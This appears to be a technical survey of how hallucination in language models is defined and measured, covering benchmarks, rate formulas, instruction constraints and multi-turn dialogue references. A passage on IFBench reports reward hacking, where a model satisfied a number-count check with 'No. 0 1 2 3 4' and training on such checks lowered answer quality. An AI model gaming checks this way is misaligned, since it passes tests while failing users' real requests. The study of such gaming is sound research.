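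*MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026) tested ten audio-capable models on 12,000 questions designed to mislead them. Each question accompanies one of 3,000 clips of music, speech or other sound. Half of the questions concern the clip itself. One asks how many times a cat meows in a recording that contains only a doorbell, and another includes the false claim that a speaker never mentions William.

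The other half ask about related facts that the clip does not contain, so they are closer to a question with no source. Some have a false premise, such as that Alberta is a US state, or cite an invented authority, such as the "Mridangam Rhythm Atlas" (a mridangam is a South Indian drum). Others have no false premise but ask for an obscure detail or for something nobody could tell from the recording, such as which microphone picked up the sound of breaking glass.

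A reply fails if it presents anything as fact without support from the clip or, for questions about related facts, from outside evidence. It passes if it corrects the premise or says that the model can't tell. For instance, if the question is which violin technique the player uses in a piano solo, "I cannot identify a violin technique from this clip" passes. An LLM judge applies a separate rubric to each question and can search the web when the question goes beyond the clip. Soi and colleagues revised the rubrics by comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels for a sample of 1,000 replies.

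Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash hallucinated in 36.5 percent of its replies. This figure includes questions without a false premise, so it does not measure only how often the model accepts one. It is also a poor guide to ordinary conversation, where few questions are traps. Still, the model could have passed every question by correcting the user or admitting uncertainty.

The HalluLens questions about invented things test the same weakness using only text. For example, a request to describe an invented printer brand implies that the brand exists. False acceptance rates on these questions ranged from 6.9 to 86.4 percent.

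### How the counts become a rate

Once an evaluator has sorted the replies into correct, wrong and declined, they can calculate a hallucination rate in several ways. Let *c*, *w* and *d* be the shares of correct, wrong and declined replies, which add up to 1. Soi and colleagues divide the number of hallucinated replies by the number of all replies, which corresponds to *w*. Bang and colleagues divide by the number of questions the model tried to answer, which gives *w*/(*c* + *w*).

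Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses a third method for its benchmark of factual questions, AA-Omniscience. The benchmark covers business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. As Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* explains, the hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all replies that were not correct. Ignoring partly correct answers, which also go into the denominator, the formula is

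$$\text{rate} = \frac{w}{w+d} = \frac{w}{1-c}$$

If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, its rate is 20/(20 + 20), or 50 percent. This means it gives wrong answers to half of the questions it doesn't get right and declines the other half. Only 20 percent of all its replies are wrong, or 25 percent of the answers it attempts.

The PreciseWikiQA results show how much the three methods can differ. The last column applies the Artificial Analysis formula to these results. All figures are percentages.

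| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, of all replies | Wrong, of attempted answers | Wrong, of replies not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 60 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 25 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 52.6 | 43.3 | 4.1 | 43 | 45 | 91 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.6 | 11.6 | 56.8 | 12 | 27 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.7 | 8.2 | 83.1 | 8 | 48 | 9 |

Among the three real models, Llama 3.1 8B has the worst rate if the evaluator counts only attempted answers and the best rate under the Artificial Analysis formula. Both rates are accurate, because the model declines almost every question but is wrong about half the time when it answers.

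The formula measures how readily a model guesses when it lacks the answer, so it can be misleading as a measure of error. Suppose the model in the worked example learns the answers to 15 of the 20 questions it used to decline. It now has 75 right, 20 wrong and 5 declined, and its rate has risen from 50 to 80 percent, although it makes no more mistakes than before. A model that got 99 questions right and one wrong would have a rate of 100 percent. The formula also counts every wrong answer as a guess, including confident answers based on a misconception.

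For these reasons, the rate needs to be read alongside accuracy. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is 40 in the worked example. Declining to answer leaves the score unchanged, so the score works like the one-point penalty for errors that Kalai and colleagues tried. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, its overall index of model intelligence weights accuracy on these questions at 10 percent and the hallucination rate at 5 percent.

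### Recent rates

The table gives the latest rates for leading models on version 1.1 of the benchmark, which dates from October 2026. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. The OpenAI figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Max | 59 |
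| Claude Fable 5.2 | Max | About 57 (calculated) |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Max | 55 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4 |

The figure for Claude Fable 5.2 follows from its other scores. It answered 79 percent of the questions correctly, the highest accuracy of any model, and its net score was 67, so it answered about 12 percent of the questions incorrectly. Dividing 12 by the 21 percent it did not answer correctly gives 57 percent. Because the published scores are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51 to 63 percent.

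Fable 5.2 therefore has one of the higher rates in the table and the best net score of all the models tested. It seldom lacks an answer, but when it does, it guesses more than half the time. The two Gemini models almost always decline or give a partial answer when they can't give the right one. Users who won't check the answers may prefer that, but those who can verify them may get more out of Fable 5.2. The rows also differ in effort setting, so part of the gap could come from how long each model reasoned.

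A low rate does not require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, comes third on the current list with 8 percent.

Comparisons over time have to allow for a change in the questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the first version had 6,000 questions, which a language model wrote from academic and industry sources. Version 1.1 has 3,000, because Artificial Analysis removed those that had become too easy. Dropping questions that a model answered correctly lowers its accuracy and net score but does not change its hallucination rate, because the formula excludes correct answers. The rate can still change if the model answered some of the dropped questions incorrectly or declined to answer them.

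On the first version, OpenAI's models guessed far more than they do now. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-5.5, at its "xhigh" effort setting, had the highest accuracy of any model, 57 percent, and a hallucination rate of 86 percent, which implies that about 37 percent of its replies were wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of 36 percent at max effort, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 50 percent. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate fell from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, both at max effort, with no loss of accuracy. GPT-6.2 Astra's higher rate of 59 percent comes from the newer set of questions, so it does not show that OpenAI's models have started to guess more again.

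## Instructions as part of the condition

An instruction sets requirements that a reply can fail to meet, such as using three bullet points or translating into Spanish. It also determines what a checker should compare the reply's claims with, and which source takes priority if two disagree. "Use only this document" makes the document the reference, while "add some background" allows facts from outside it. "Assume the meeting was on Tuesday" replaces a single fact, and "write a story" exempts most of the claims from checking.

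### One document and one reply

Suppose the minutes of a town council record that it met on Monday and voted 7 to 2 to close the library. A model replies, "The council met on Tuesday and voted 7 to 2 to close the library, which opened in 1962." The library did open in 1962, but that date isn't in the minutes. The table shows how the verdict on this reply changes with the instruction.

| Instruction | Met on Tuesday | Voted 7 to 2 | Opened in 1962 | Hallucination? |
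|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the minutes and use nothing else | Contradicted | Supported | Absent | Yes |
| Summarise the minutes and add background | Contradicted | Supported | Supported | Yes |
| Assume the meeting was on Tuesday, and otherwise use only the minutes | Supported | Supported | Absent | Yes |
| Assume the meeting was on Tuesday, and add background | Supported | Supported | Supported | No |
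| Write a story based on the minutes | Not asserted | Not asserted | Not asserted | No |
| Assume the meeting was on Tuesday, add background and use three bullet points | Supported | Supported | Supported | Disputed |

A detector needs the instruction as well as the minutes and the reply. Without the instruction, it has to give the same verdict in every row, so it will be wrong in some of them.

Users often don't state the reference, so the evaluator has to infer it from the kind of task. In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a detector that distinguishes eleven types of hallucination and decided by hand which types could occur in each task. Unsupported content counts as an error if the task requires strict adherence to a text, but not if the user wants new information.

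Two instructions can also conflict. A company might tell its chatbot to answer only from the help pages, and a customer might then tell it to use whatever it knows. In the *IF-RewardBench* tests (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt) take priority over the user's.

### Stipulated facts and fiction

A user who says "assume the meeting was on Tuesday" doesn't want a correction, unlike a user who gets the day wrong by mistake. The checker also has to follow the consequences of the assumption. If the council must publish its decisions within two days, the deadline moves from Wednesday to Thursday, so a reply that gives Thursday is right even if the minutes list Wednesday. The vote and everything else that doesn't depend on the day stay the same.

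Looking things up is of limited use here. Liu and colleagues give the example of asking whether birds could still fly if gravity doubled. A search can supply facts about wings and air, but someone still has to work out the answer.

A stipulation also can't change the actual state of a system that the model operates. In Liu and colleagues' payment form example, the instruction to click "Submit" doesn't create a Submit button, and their conflict rule gives the web page priority over the instruction. A user can ask the model to reason as if the button existed, but the model still can't click it.

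Xu and colleagues exclude creative fiction from their category of fabricated facts because the model does not present fictional events as true. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, distinguish creativity, which they describe as deliberate and goal-directed, from hallucination, which is usually unintended. A detector can't easily observe whether a model meant to invent something, so the instruction is a more practical test. For example, an invented council vote is a fabrication if the user asked for a summary of the minutes, but not if they asked for a story.

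Fiction can still contain hallucinations. If the user asks for a left-handed heroine, a story that makes her right-handed contradicts the condition. A historical story may have to use real dates. The statement "this is based on a real case" in a note after the story is an ordinary factual claim.

Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) built a benchmark from real conversations in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*. They left out groups of requests that mainly involved stories or code because they saw no objective way to evaluate them. The hallucination rate they report is therefore little evidence about creative writing.

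### Is a failed requirement a hallucination?

In the last row of the table, every claim is acceptable but the reply has no bullet points. Huang and colleagues would count this as a hallucination under their category of instruction inconsistency. The category covers only unintentional failures to follow harmless instructions, and excludes deviations that serve safety guidelines. Alansari and Luqman adopt the category and give the example of a user who asks for a one-sentence summary and gets a full paragraph. The formal definition in *Loki's Dance of Illusions* is equally broad, since it counts a reply as a hallucination if it fails any one instruction in the query.

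The argument for this view is that hallucination originally meant unfaithfulness to the input, and the instruction is part of the input. A reply that ignores the instruction is therefore unfaithful, even if every statement in it is true.

Liu and colleagues disagree that failing to follow an instruction counts as hallucination. They reserve the term for errors that come from a wrong picture of the world, and would call a missing bullet point an instruction-following error.

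The two views agree when a reply falsely claims to have met the requirement, for example by putting "Here is the Spanish translation" above an English sentence. Lists often make this kind of claim implicitly. If a user asks for three explorers born in Spain, listing someone implies that they were born there, and a checker can test that claim by expanding each item into a full sentence.

The choice of definition can change a published rate considerably. Ren and colleagues labelled 800 replies from conversations held in 2023 and found hallucinations in 251 (31.4 percent). They classed 85 of those as conflicting with the user's input, and without these the rate would fall to about 21 percent. The narrow view would probably give a rate between the two, because the input-conflict category can also include replies that misstate something the user supplied.

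In one example, a user asked how to make amphetamines, and the model described what amphetamine is instead. Ren and colleagues, who take the broad view, labelled this a hallucination, but it could fall under Huang and colleagues' exception for safety.

For someone building a detector, the main advantage of the broad view is that it covers replies that are true but useless. The disadvantage is that a single label covers faults with different remedies. Retrieval may correct a wrong date, but it won't remove an extra bullet point. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang et al., 2026) uses one label for incorrect replies across 17 datasets that include summaries, mathematics, code and calls to software tools. A detector's overall score on such a collection doesn't show which faults it can find.

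Missed requirements are also hard to detect. Xu and colleagues tested their main detector on 2,248 examples, half correct and half with an error inserted by GPT-4o. Its F1 score was 85 for unsupported information, 63 for doing the wrong kind of task and 47 for missing a requirement such as length or tone. It did even worse on some factual errors, which Xu and colleagues attribute mainly to the model's limited background knowledge.

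The detector's task is clearer under the narrow view because it involves only comparing claims with a reference, not judging whether a paragraph is formal enough or a summary is short enough. But a developer who relied on this detector alone could end up with a model that makes true statements and ignores the request. Developers therefore need a second test for requirements under the narrow view. They also need one under the broad view if they want to know what went wrong.

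### The intent hallucination study

In *Beyond Facts*, Hao, Yu and You (2025) gave the name "intent hallucination" to replies that omit or misinterpret part of a request. Formally, they describe the model as responding to a different set of constraints from the one in the user's query. Nobody can observe the model's set directly, so their method checks the reply against the constraints in the query.

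A language model, GPT-4o by default, first checks whether the query includes all the material it refers to. If something is missing, the procedure stops and asks for it. Otherwise GPT-4o identifies the subject, action and context, splits the query into single requirements and sorts them into three groups:

- **Mandatory** constraints concern location, time, subject or action, and have a weight of 3.
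- **Important** constraints concern quantities or qualifiers, and have a weight of 2.
- **Optional** constraints are all the others, including exclusions, and have a weight of 1.

GPT-4o then decides whether the reply satisfies each constraint. Let $C_g(q)$ be the constraints of type *g* in query *q*, let $\alpha_g$ be their weight, and let *S*(*c*, *y*) be 1 if reply *y* satisfies constraint *c* and 0 if it doesn't. The score runs from 0 to 10:

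$$\text{CS}(q,y)=10\times\frac{\sum_g \alpha_g\sum_{c\in C_g(q)}S(c,y)}{\sum_g \alpha_g\,|C_g(q)|}$$

One query asks for three European explorers who sailed round the world before the eighteenth century and were not born in England or Portugal. Suppose GPT-4o labels three constraints mandatory (European explorers, sailing round the world, the period), one important (three names) and one optional (the excluded birthplaces), giving a total weight of 12. A reply that fails only on birthplace scores 10 × 11/12, or 9.2, which Hao and colleagues class as strong adherence. If GPT-4o treated birthplace as a location, that constraint would become mandatory and the same reply would score 7.9. The study also reports how many replies earn a "perfect" score of 10, a count that does not depend on the weights.

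GPT-4o answered this query with Ferdinand Magellan and added that he was from Portugal. When asked for festivals celebrated only in England, it named Midsummer while acknowledging that Scandinavia celebrates it too. Hao and colleagues conclude that models often seem aware of what they are omitting. Both answers fit Liu and colleagues' description of an instruction-following error rather well, since the model stated the relevant fact correctly but still gave an unsuitable answer.

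Hao and colleagues also treat a similar answer that names Magellan as factually accurate, but Magellan died in the Philippines before the voyage was complete. A list can therefore fail a factual condition without containing an obviously false sentence, so the checker has to test each item against each condition.

### Results by number of constraints

The benchmark, FaithQA, has 20,068 queries. To test whether models omit constraints, 3,000 queries ask for lists of facts and 2,000 ask for stories or poems. The other 15,068 test for misinterpretation by leaving out material the task requires. Hao and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 on samples of 150 questions for each category and difficulty level.

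The table gives the percentage of perfect replies for four of the models. Easy queries have up to four constraints and hard ones have more. The figures for lists are averages across questions about culture, history and technology.

| Model | Lists, easy | Lists, hard | Stories, easy | Stories, hard | Poems, easy | Poems, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54 | 44 | 53 | 22 | 44 | 35 |
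| Llama 3 70B | 52 | 62 | 36 | 22 | 51 | 51 |
| Llama 3 8B | 51 | 41 | 32 | 17 | 33 | 20 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 48 | 33 | 43 | 21 | 48 | 45 |

The rate of perfect replies to the list questions usually declines as constraints are added, though Hao and colleagues write that it does so consistently. Across the seven models and three topics, the rate fell in 16 of 21 comparisons and rose in the other five.

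The list questions also don't isolate the effect of adding constraints. Hao and colleagues put fewer constraints in questions about well-known subjects and more in questions about obscure ones, so the hard questions may be harder partly because models know less about their subjects. The story and poem prompts avoid this problem because each used a random selection from 40 constraints.

Even there, the rate of perfect replies can fall even if models handle each constraint equally well, because a reply with more to get right has more chances to fail, as with the one-claim rule in FACTS Grounding. GPT-4o's average score for stories fell from 8.41 to 7.58, a much smaller change than the drop in perfect replies.

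In a separate fact-check, between 14 and 98 percent of the lists that failed a constraint were factually accurate, depending on the model, topic and difficulty. A detector that looked only for false statements would have passed these lists, which is why Hao and colleagues wanted a different test.

Models did worst when material was missing, with perfect replies in only 4 to 29 percent of cases. Some invented the missing article, and others changed the task. For instance, when asked how well a response answered a query that hadn't been provided, they assessed how well the response summarised the article.

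To validate the score, Hao and colleagues had people grade 1,000 replies. The mean squared error against the human grades was 0.50 for the constraint score and 4.72 when GPT-4o rated each reply as a whole. This comparison is biased towards the constraint score, because the human graders also had to calculate their grades from the constraints. The low error shows that GPT-4o can apply the method much as people do, but not that the weights match what users care about.

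### Checking the constraints

A checker can start by listing everything the user asked for and deciding what evidence each item needs. Suppose the user wants a plain-language account of the library decision in three bullet points, with the council's reasons, based only on the minutes and saved to a shared folder.

| Part of the request | Evidence needed | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Three bullet points | The reply | Code |
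| Plain language | The reply | LLM judge or person |
| The council's reasons | The reply and the minutes | LLM judge or person |
| Saved to the shared folder | The folder or a log of actions | Code |
| Based only on the minutes | The reply and the minutes | Support check |

The last item belongs in the support check because it sets the reference. If the checker also scored it as a constraint, one invented detail would count twice. The checker can't verify the folder item from the reply. If the model reports saving a file when it didn't, the reply also contains a false claim.

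Recent benchmarks make similar distinctions. *ANCHOR* (2026), which tests coding agents, specifies for each checklist item whether the evidence is the changed code, the record of the agent's actions or the messages attached to its changes. *LIFT* (2026) uses code to check the constraints that a program can verify and an LLM judge to check the rest. The judge sees only the part of the text that the constraint applies to, so it doesn't have to search a long document for it.

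The checklist must include the main request as well as the conditions attached to it. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) examined IFBench, a benchmark that uses code to check conditions such as word or numeral counts. When asked to answer a question and include exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and received full credit. LLM judges gave this reply 2.00 out of 10 for quality, and 9.33 for the model's answer to the same question without the condition.

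Training can make the problem worse. When Yoon and colleagues rewarded small models for passing such checks, the average share of prompts on which the models met the conditions rose from 27 to 45 percent across five setups, but answer quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. When they adjusted the reward to favour replies that were also probable answers to the request alone, the models met the conditions on 35 percent of prompts and quality was about 4.6.

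When code can't verify a constraint, a judge must, and the judge also needs testing. *SEQUOR* (2026) tests the judge on replies already known to satisfy or violate a constraint. Wen and colleagues had people label 6,011 replies to 842 instructions, which averaged more than five constraints each, and compared the labels with LLM judges' verdicts. The table gives the judges' F1 scores for recognising constraints that a reply met and those it violated.

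| Judge | Constraints met | Constraints violated |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.30 |

The replies met about 75 percent of the constraints, so a judge that passed everything would score about 0.85 in the first column and zero in the second. The second column therefore matters more for a detector. Even people found violations difficult to spot. Constraints on style or on the situation a reply should fit were harder to verify than objective ones.

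Evaluators should then report the results separately from the score for factual support. If the two are averaged, a reply with three bullet points and the wrong vote count could score well because it meets two of the three requirements. Evaluators can instead use the requirements to disqualify replies before scoring factual support, as FACTS Grounding does when it removes evasive replies before counting the grounded ones.

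*Intent Engine* (2026) calls all its errors hallucinations but reports them by type. The system turns plain-language requests about computing services into formal performance targets. Compared with a model prompted without examples, it reduced the rate of invented constraints from 30.5 to 0.8 percent and the rate of format errors from 10.1 to 0.4 percent. Missing or incorrect values fell less, from 19.6 to 7.7 percent, and made up most of the remaining errors, which a developer could not tell from the combined rate alone.

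## Dialogue history as the condition

After a few messages, a chatbot's input contains the user's statements, the chatbot's own replies and often an attached document or search results. Some of this may contain unnoticed mistakes, and a new reply can agree with one message while contradicting another. To check a reply against the conversation, an evaluator therefore has to decide which parts count as evidence for which claims.

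### The authority of different turns

In Liu and colleagues' framework, the dialogue so far is part of the reference world, and the conflict rule determines which message prevails when messages disagree. A fixed ranking, such as user first, document second and chatbot last, is a poor conflict rule because a speaker can be authoritative on one subject and unreliable on another.

Users are the final authority on what they want, plan and prefer, such as whether they are vegetarian, but they may be wrong about other facts, such as whether tofu contains gluten. A document is the best evidence of its own contents, even if the user who attached it remembers them differently, as when a tenant misremembers the rent in a lease. A tool result shows what the tool returned at a particular moment, so a share price may be out of date an hour later. The model's earlier replies are evidence only of what the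 model said.

The order of messages also matters. When users change their minds, the newer statement replaces the older one, but an instruction that nobody has withdrawn, such as a request for short answers, stays in force. Recency should not settle conflicts between different speakers. For example, the model's latest reply should not override a document that the user attached at the start.

### A six-turn example

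Suppose a user attaches a hotel's booking confirmation and writes that they will arrive on 12 May and leave on 16 May. The confirmation gives a check-in time of 3 pm and a price of 15 euros for breakfast. In the second turn, the model replies that the stay lasts four nights, that breakfast is free and that the hotel is a ten-minute walk from the station. The four nights follow from the user's dates, but the claim about breakfast contradicts the confirmation, and the confirmation does not mention the station.

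The user then corrects the arrival date to 14 May and asks about the weather. The model calls a forecasting tool, which returns rain for 14 May, and reports this in the fourth turn. In the fifth turn, the user asks for a summary of the trip to send to a friend. In the sixth, the model writes a summary that lists arrival on 12 May, a stay of four nights, check-in from 3 pm, free breakfast, a ten-minute walk from the station and rain on 14 May.

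Four rules are enough to judge these claims:

1. The user's latest statement settles the dates.
2. The confirmation settles what the hotel offers. If it doesn't cover something, the claim is absent, not false.
3. The tool result settles what the forecast was.
4. The model's earlier replies support only claims about what the model said.

| Claim in the summary | Agrees with | Conflicts with | Verdict |
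|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival on 12 May | User's first message | User's correction | Contradicted |
| Four nights | Model's first reply | The corrected dates | Contradicted |
| Check-in from 3 pm | Confirmation | – | Supported |
| Free breakfast | Model's first reply | Confirmation | Contradicted |
| Ten-minute walk | Model's first reply | – | Absent |
| Rain on 14 May | Tool result | – | Supported |

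Every claim in the summary agrees with some earlier turn, so a detector that accepts support from any turn would pass the whole summary. A detector that rejects any claim conflicting with an earlier turn would also fail, because a correct summary would give arrival on 14 May, two nights and breakfast for 15 euros, and each of those details conflicts with an earlier turn.

A correction can also affect more than the words it replaces. Nobody in the conversation mentioned two nights, so the checker has to work that out from the new arrival date and the unchanged departure date.

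### Whether the model's own error can count as support

The fourth rule is the most open to dispute. An evaluator could relax it by counting the model's earlier replies as support wherever no better source covers the matter. Free breakfast would still be contradicted by the confirmation, but the ten-minute walk would count as supported, even though the model invented that detail and its only support is the model's own earlier reply. A model could then make such inventions acceptable by repeating them, which is a good reason to keep the strict rule.

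Under the strict rule, a checker can still use the earlier replies to trace each repeated claim back to where it first appeared and judge it there. The claim about rain comes from the forecast, but the claim about the walk to the station has no source.

Choices are an exception. If the model suggests three names for a boat and the user picks the second, later replies should use that name. The user's decision settles the name, but a user can't make a claim true by accepting it. Suppose the user had written, "Good, I won't buy any food, since breakfast is free." The user would be repeating the model's error, so the message would add no evidence. A detector that trusts users over models would accept the error.

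Zhang and colleagues' type of context-conflicting hallucination covers conflict with what the model has already written, so it needs an exception for replies that correct an earlier mistake. If a model has wrongly said that breakfast is free, the best reply is "Breakfast costs 15 euros; I was wrong to call it free", even though it contradicts the earlier turn. Giving the new price without mentioning the mistake would be accurate but less helpful, because the user would see two prices and not know which to believe.

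### Conversations based on a supplied text

Researchers encountered this mixture of sources in knowledge-grounded dialogue systems before general chatbots became common. Wizard of Wikipedia, a well-known training dataset, consists of conversations between two people, one of whom (the wizard) could read relevant Wikipedia passages. A model trained on it receives the conversation and a passage and learns to write the wizard's next reply. The conversation determines what the reply should be about and what its pronouns refer to, while the passage is the reference for its facts.

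*Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2022) introduced BEGIN, a benchmark of about 12,000 replies by models trained on three collections of this kind. Annotators gave each reply one of three labels. A reply is fully attributable if the passage supports all of its information, not fully attributable if some of the information goes beyond the passage or conflicts with it, and generic if it is too vague to convey anything in particular, such as "That's really interesting." Because generic replies have their own label, a system can't appear faithful just by being vague. However, the second label covers both claims that contradict the passage and claims that are absent from it, so BEGIN does not show how often a model contradicts its passage.

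The human-written replies were a large part of the problem. Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) examined three standard collections, including Wizard of Wikipedia, in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* and found that more than 60 percent of the replies contained material the supplied passage did not support. Models trained on these replies hallucinated even more than the people had. As with the journalists' summaries in the 2020 study, the unsupported statements were not necessarily false, since the wizards were chatting and drew on their own memories and tastes.

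For *FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022), annotators rewrote unsupported replies in Wizard of Wikipedia so that they relied on the passage. Where the passage did not answer the question, the new reply could say so and offer something related. The resulting dataset has 50,761 turns in 5,649 conversations. A classifier trained on it to recognise unfaithful replies scored 12.8 F1 points higher on BEGIN than classifiers trained on existing data for judging dialogue coherence. Human judges also found models trained on the edited conversations more engaging.

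### Opinions, small talk and personas

Much of an ordinary conversation, such as "Thanks, happy to help", makes no factual claim that a passage could support. "Jazz is wonderful" expresses a taste, so a checker can leave it alone unless the task forbids opinions. But a factual claim phrased as an opinion still needs checking. "I think the album came out in 1962" gives a date, and "I love that she wrote it at nineteen" assumes that she did.

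Claims about personal experience raise a different problem. A wizard who wrote "I saw them play in Chicago" may have been telling the truth, even though the passage could not confirm it. When a model trained on that reply writes the same sentence, the claim is false because the model has never attended a concert. *FaithDial* avoids this problem by treating the replies as those of an information service, which has no personal experiences to report.

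An assigned persona changes the reference. If the operator's instructions introduce the model as Marta, a retired sailor from Porto, "I grew up in Porto" follows them closely enough for most purposes, while "I have never been on a ship" contradicts them. The instructions don't mention Marta's favourite meal, and in role-play the model may invent one, but if it later names a different one, that reply will be inconsistent with the character. This is a second exception to the rule about a model's earlier statements, because in fiction those statements help create the world that later claims describe. They still cannot settle facts outside the fiction, such as how much diesel a real boat needs to reach Madeira.

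### Contradicting or misusing earlier turns

*DiaHalu* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is one of the first benchmarks for detecting hallucinations across a whole conversation. Language models produced the dialogues, and people labelled them. The categories cover factual errors as well as incoherence and self-contradiction, which earlier benchmarks often ignored because they tested single sentences or passages. For example, a detector that receives only the eighth turn of a conversation cannot tell whether it contradicts the second.

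Newer work goes beyond plain contradiction and tests whether a model can identify which earlier information is still valid. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 configurations of recent models on 209 tasks in Chinese, each with 12 to 76 turns. In one task, a formula links annual subscription prices to monthly ones, and the user raises a set of prices and later changes them back. A model that quotes a price from the middle of the conversation is wrong, even though that price appears in an earlier turn. In another task, the user mentions cat hair on the couch and, dozens of turns later, asks for flowers that are easy to grow. Lilies are poisonous to cats, so a model that recommends them fails the whole task.

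Ambiguous words make this harder. In one task, a user sets a rule for handling refund tickets, discusses another kind of ticket much later, and then asks whether "it" is still handled the same way. Both the model and anyone checking its answer have to work out that "it" refers to the refund tickets.

The best configuration, GPT-5.5, met every requirement in 41.1 percent of its responses. That figure depends on how strict the test is. Each task has between 3 and 176 items to check, and a response fails if it misses any of them. Ye and colleagues selected the 209 tasks from 1,340 candidates partly for their difficulty. They wrote the answers and scoring criteria before adding irrelevant turns, and checked that the additions did not change the right answer, so the extra length made the tasks harder without making them ambiguous.

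Ye and colleagues do not call these failures hallucinations. They labelled 1,875 conversations that a filter had flagged as likely to contain problems and found a substantive problem in 1,354. Of those, 643 fitted their six kinds of failure, such as using outdated values or mistaking what a word refers to. They put hallucinations among the rest. If hallucination were defined relative to the current state of the conversation, stating an outdated price as current would also be a hallucination. A company that used the narrower definition to count its chatbot's hallucinations would leave out such errors.

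*When History Helps and Hurts* (Sun, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares models' accuracy in conversation with their accuracy when the user gives them the same information in one message, which *Hy-MultiTurn* does not do. The study covers 13 models that accept images, video or sound. Each of its 7,000 tasks has one version that supplies the question and the relevant clip directly, and another in which the model has to find one of them in the conversation. The median model's accuracy was 93.7 percent with direct input and 72.3 percent in conversation.

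The conversations come in pairs that separate two uses of history. In one conversation, the user shows a new clip and asks the model to apply an earlier question to it, so the model still needs that question but may not need the old answer. In the other, the user shows a new clip but asks about an earlier clip. The table gives median accuracy in the longer conversations, which have five user turns with clips.

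| Task | Other clip causes little conflict | Other clip supports a different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier question, new clip | 79.5 | 48.5 |
| New question, earlier clip | 78.9 | 19.9 |

In the last case, the answer is often correct for a clip other than the one asked about, so a checker who looked for support anywhere in the conversation would miss the error. Models range from 4.2 percent for MiMo-Audio to 79.2 percent for Qwen3.7-Plus. Sun and colleagues refined the tasks to find measurable effects of history, so the size of these drops does not show how often models make such mistakes in everyday use.

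### HalluHard

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, February 2026), the largest recent test of hallucination over several turns, uses a different reference and checks whether the source that the model cites for a claim supports it. Its definition of hallucination is close to that of Bang and colleagues, but the test requires the model to cite sources instead of using Wikipedia as a stand-in for the training data.

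The benchmark begins with 950 seed questions:

- 250 about law, most of them from an existing set of verified legal questions and 50 modelled on past California bar exams.
- 250 about research, half based on papers with 5 to 30 citations and half on papers with more than 1,000.
- 250 about medicine, based on published guidelines such as those of NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England.
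- 200 about programming in Python, R, Scala and Elixir.

After each of the model's first two answers, another language model plays the user and writes a follow-up question based on the conversation, so each conversation has three answers. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources at the point where the answer relies on them.

For law, research and medicine, a program extracts claims that come with a citation and searches for the cited source. It can run up to five rounds of searches and open full web pages and PDFs, whereas older methods often relied on the short extracts in search results. GPT-5-mini then checks whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either test counts as a hallucination. One answer correctly cited SimpleQA but described it as covering time-sensitive knowledge, when its designers required answers that do not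 change over time.

A claim with only partial support counts as a failure, and a legal citation fails if its year or page number is wrong. The model's statements that it would need to check a source do not count as hallucinations, and neither do claims whose sources the judge cannot open.

Answers about programming seldom cite anything, so the judge looks at the whole reply. It fails the reply for installing or importing something that doesn't exist, calling a function that doesn't exist, or passing an invented argument to a function. In one example, the code calls `pandas.read_jsonl`, which pandas does not have.

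To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the seed questions in each of the first three fields and checked up to five claims per answer, for a total of at most 1,500 claims per field. They used all 200 programming questions. The table gives hallucination rates in percent for some of the 17 configurations they tested.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
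| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2 thinking with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 31.7 | 61.9 |
| GPT-5 nano | 77.3 | 96.9 | 95.3 | 71.0 | 85.1 |

The best average, 30.2 percent, combines a share of claims in the first three fields with a share of replies in programming, where a single bad line can make a whole reply fail. It was also measured on models from late 2025. The benchmark's public leaderboard has included newer models, among them Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5, since July 2026, so 30.2 percent may not be the rate of today's best models.

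A rate of 84 percent for research questions also does not mean that 84 percent of the claims were false, because a true claim fails if its citation is incorrect or the cited paper does not cover it. The program extracts only claims that have a citation, so it does not count false claims without one.

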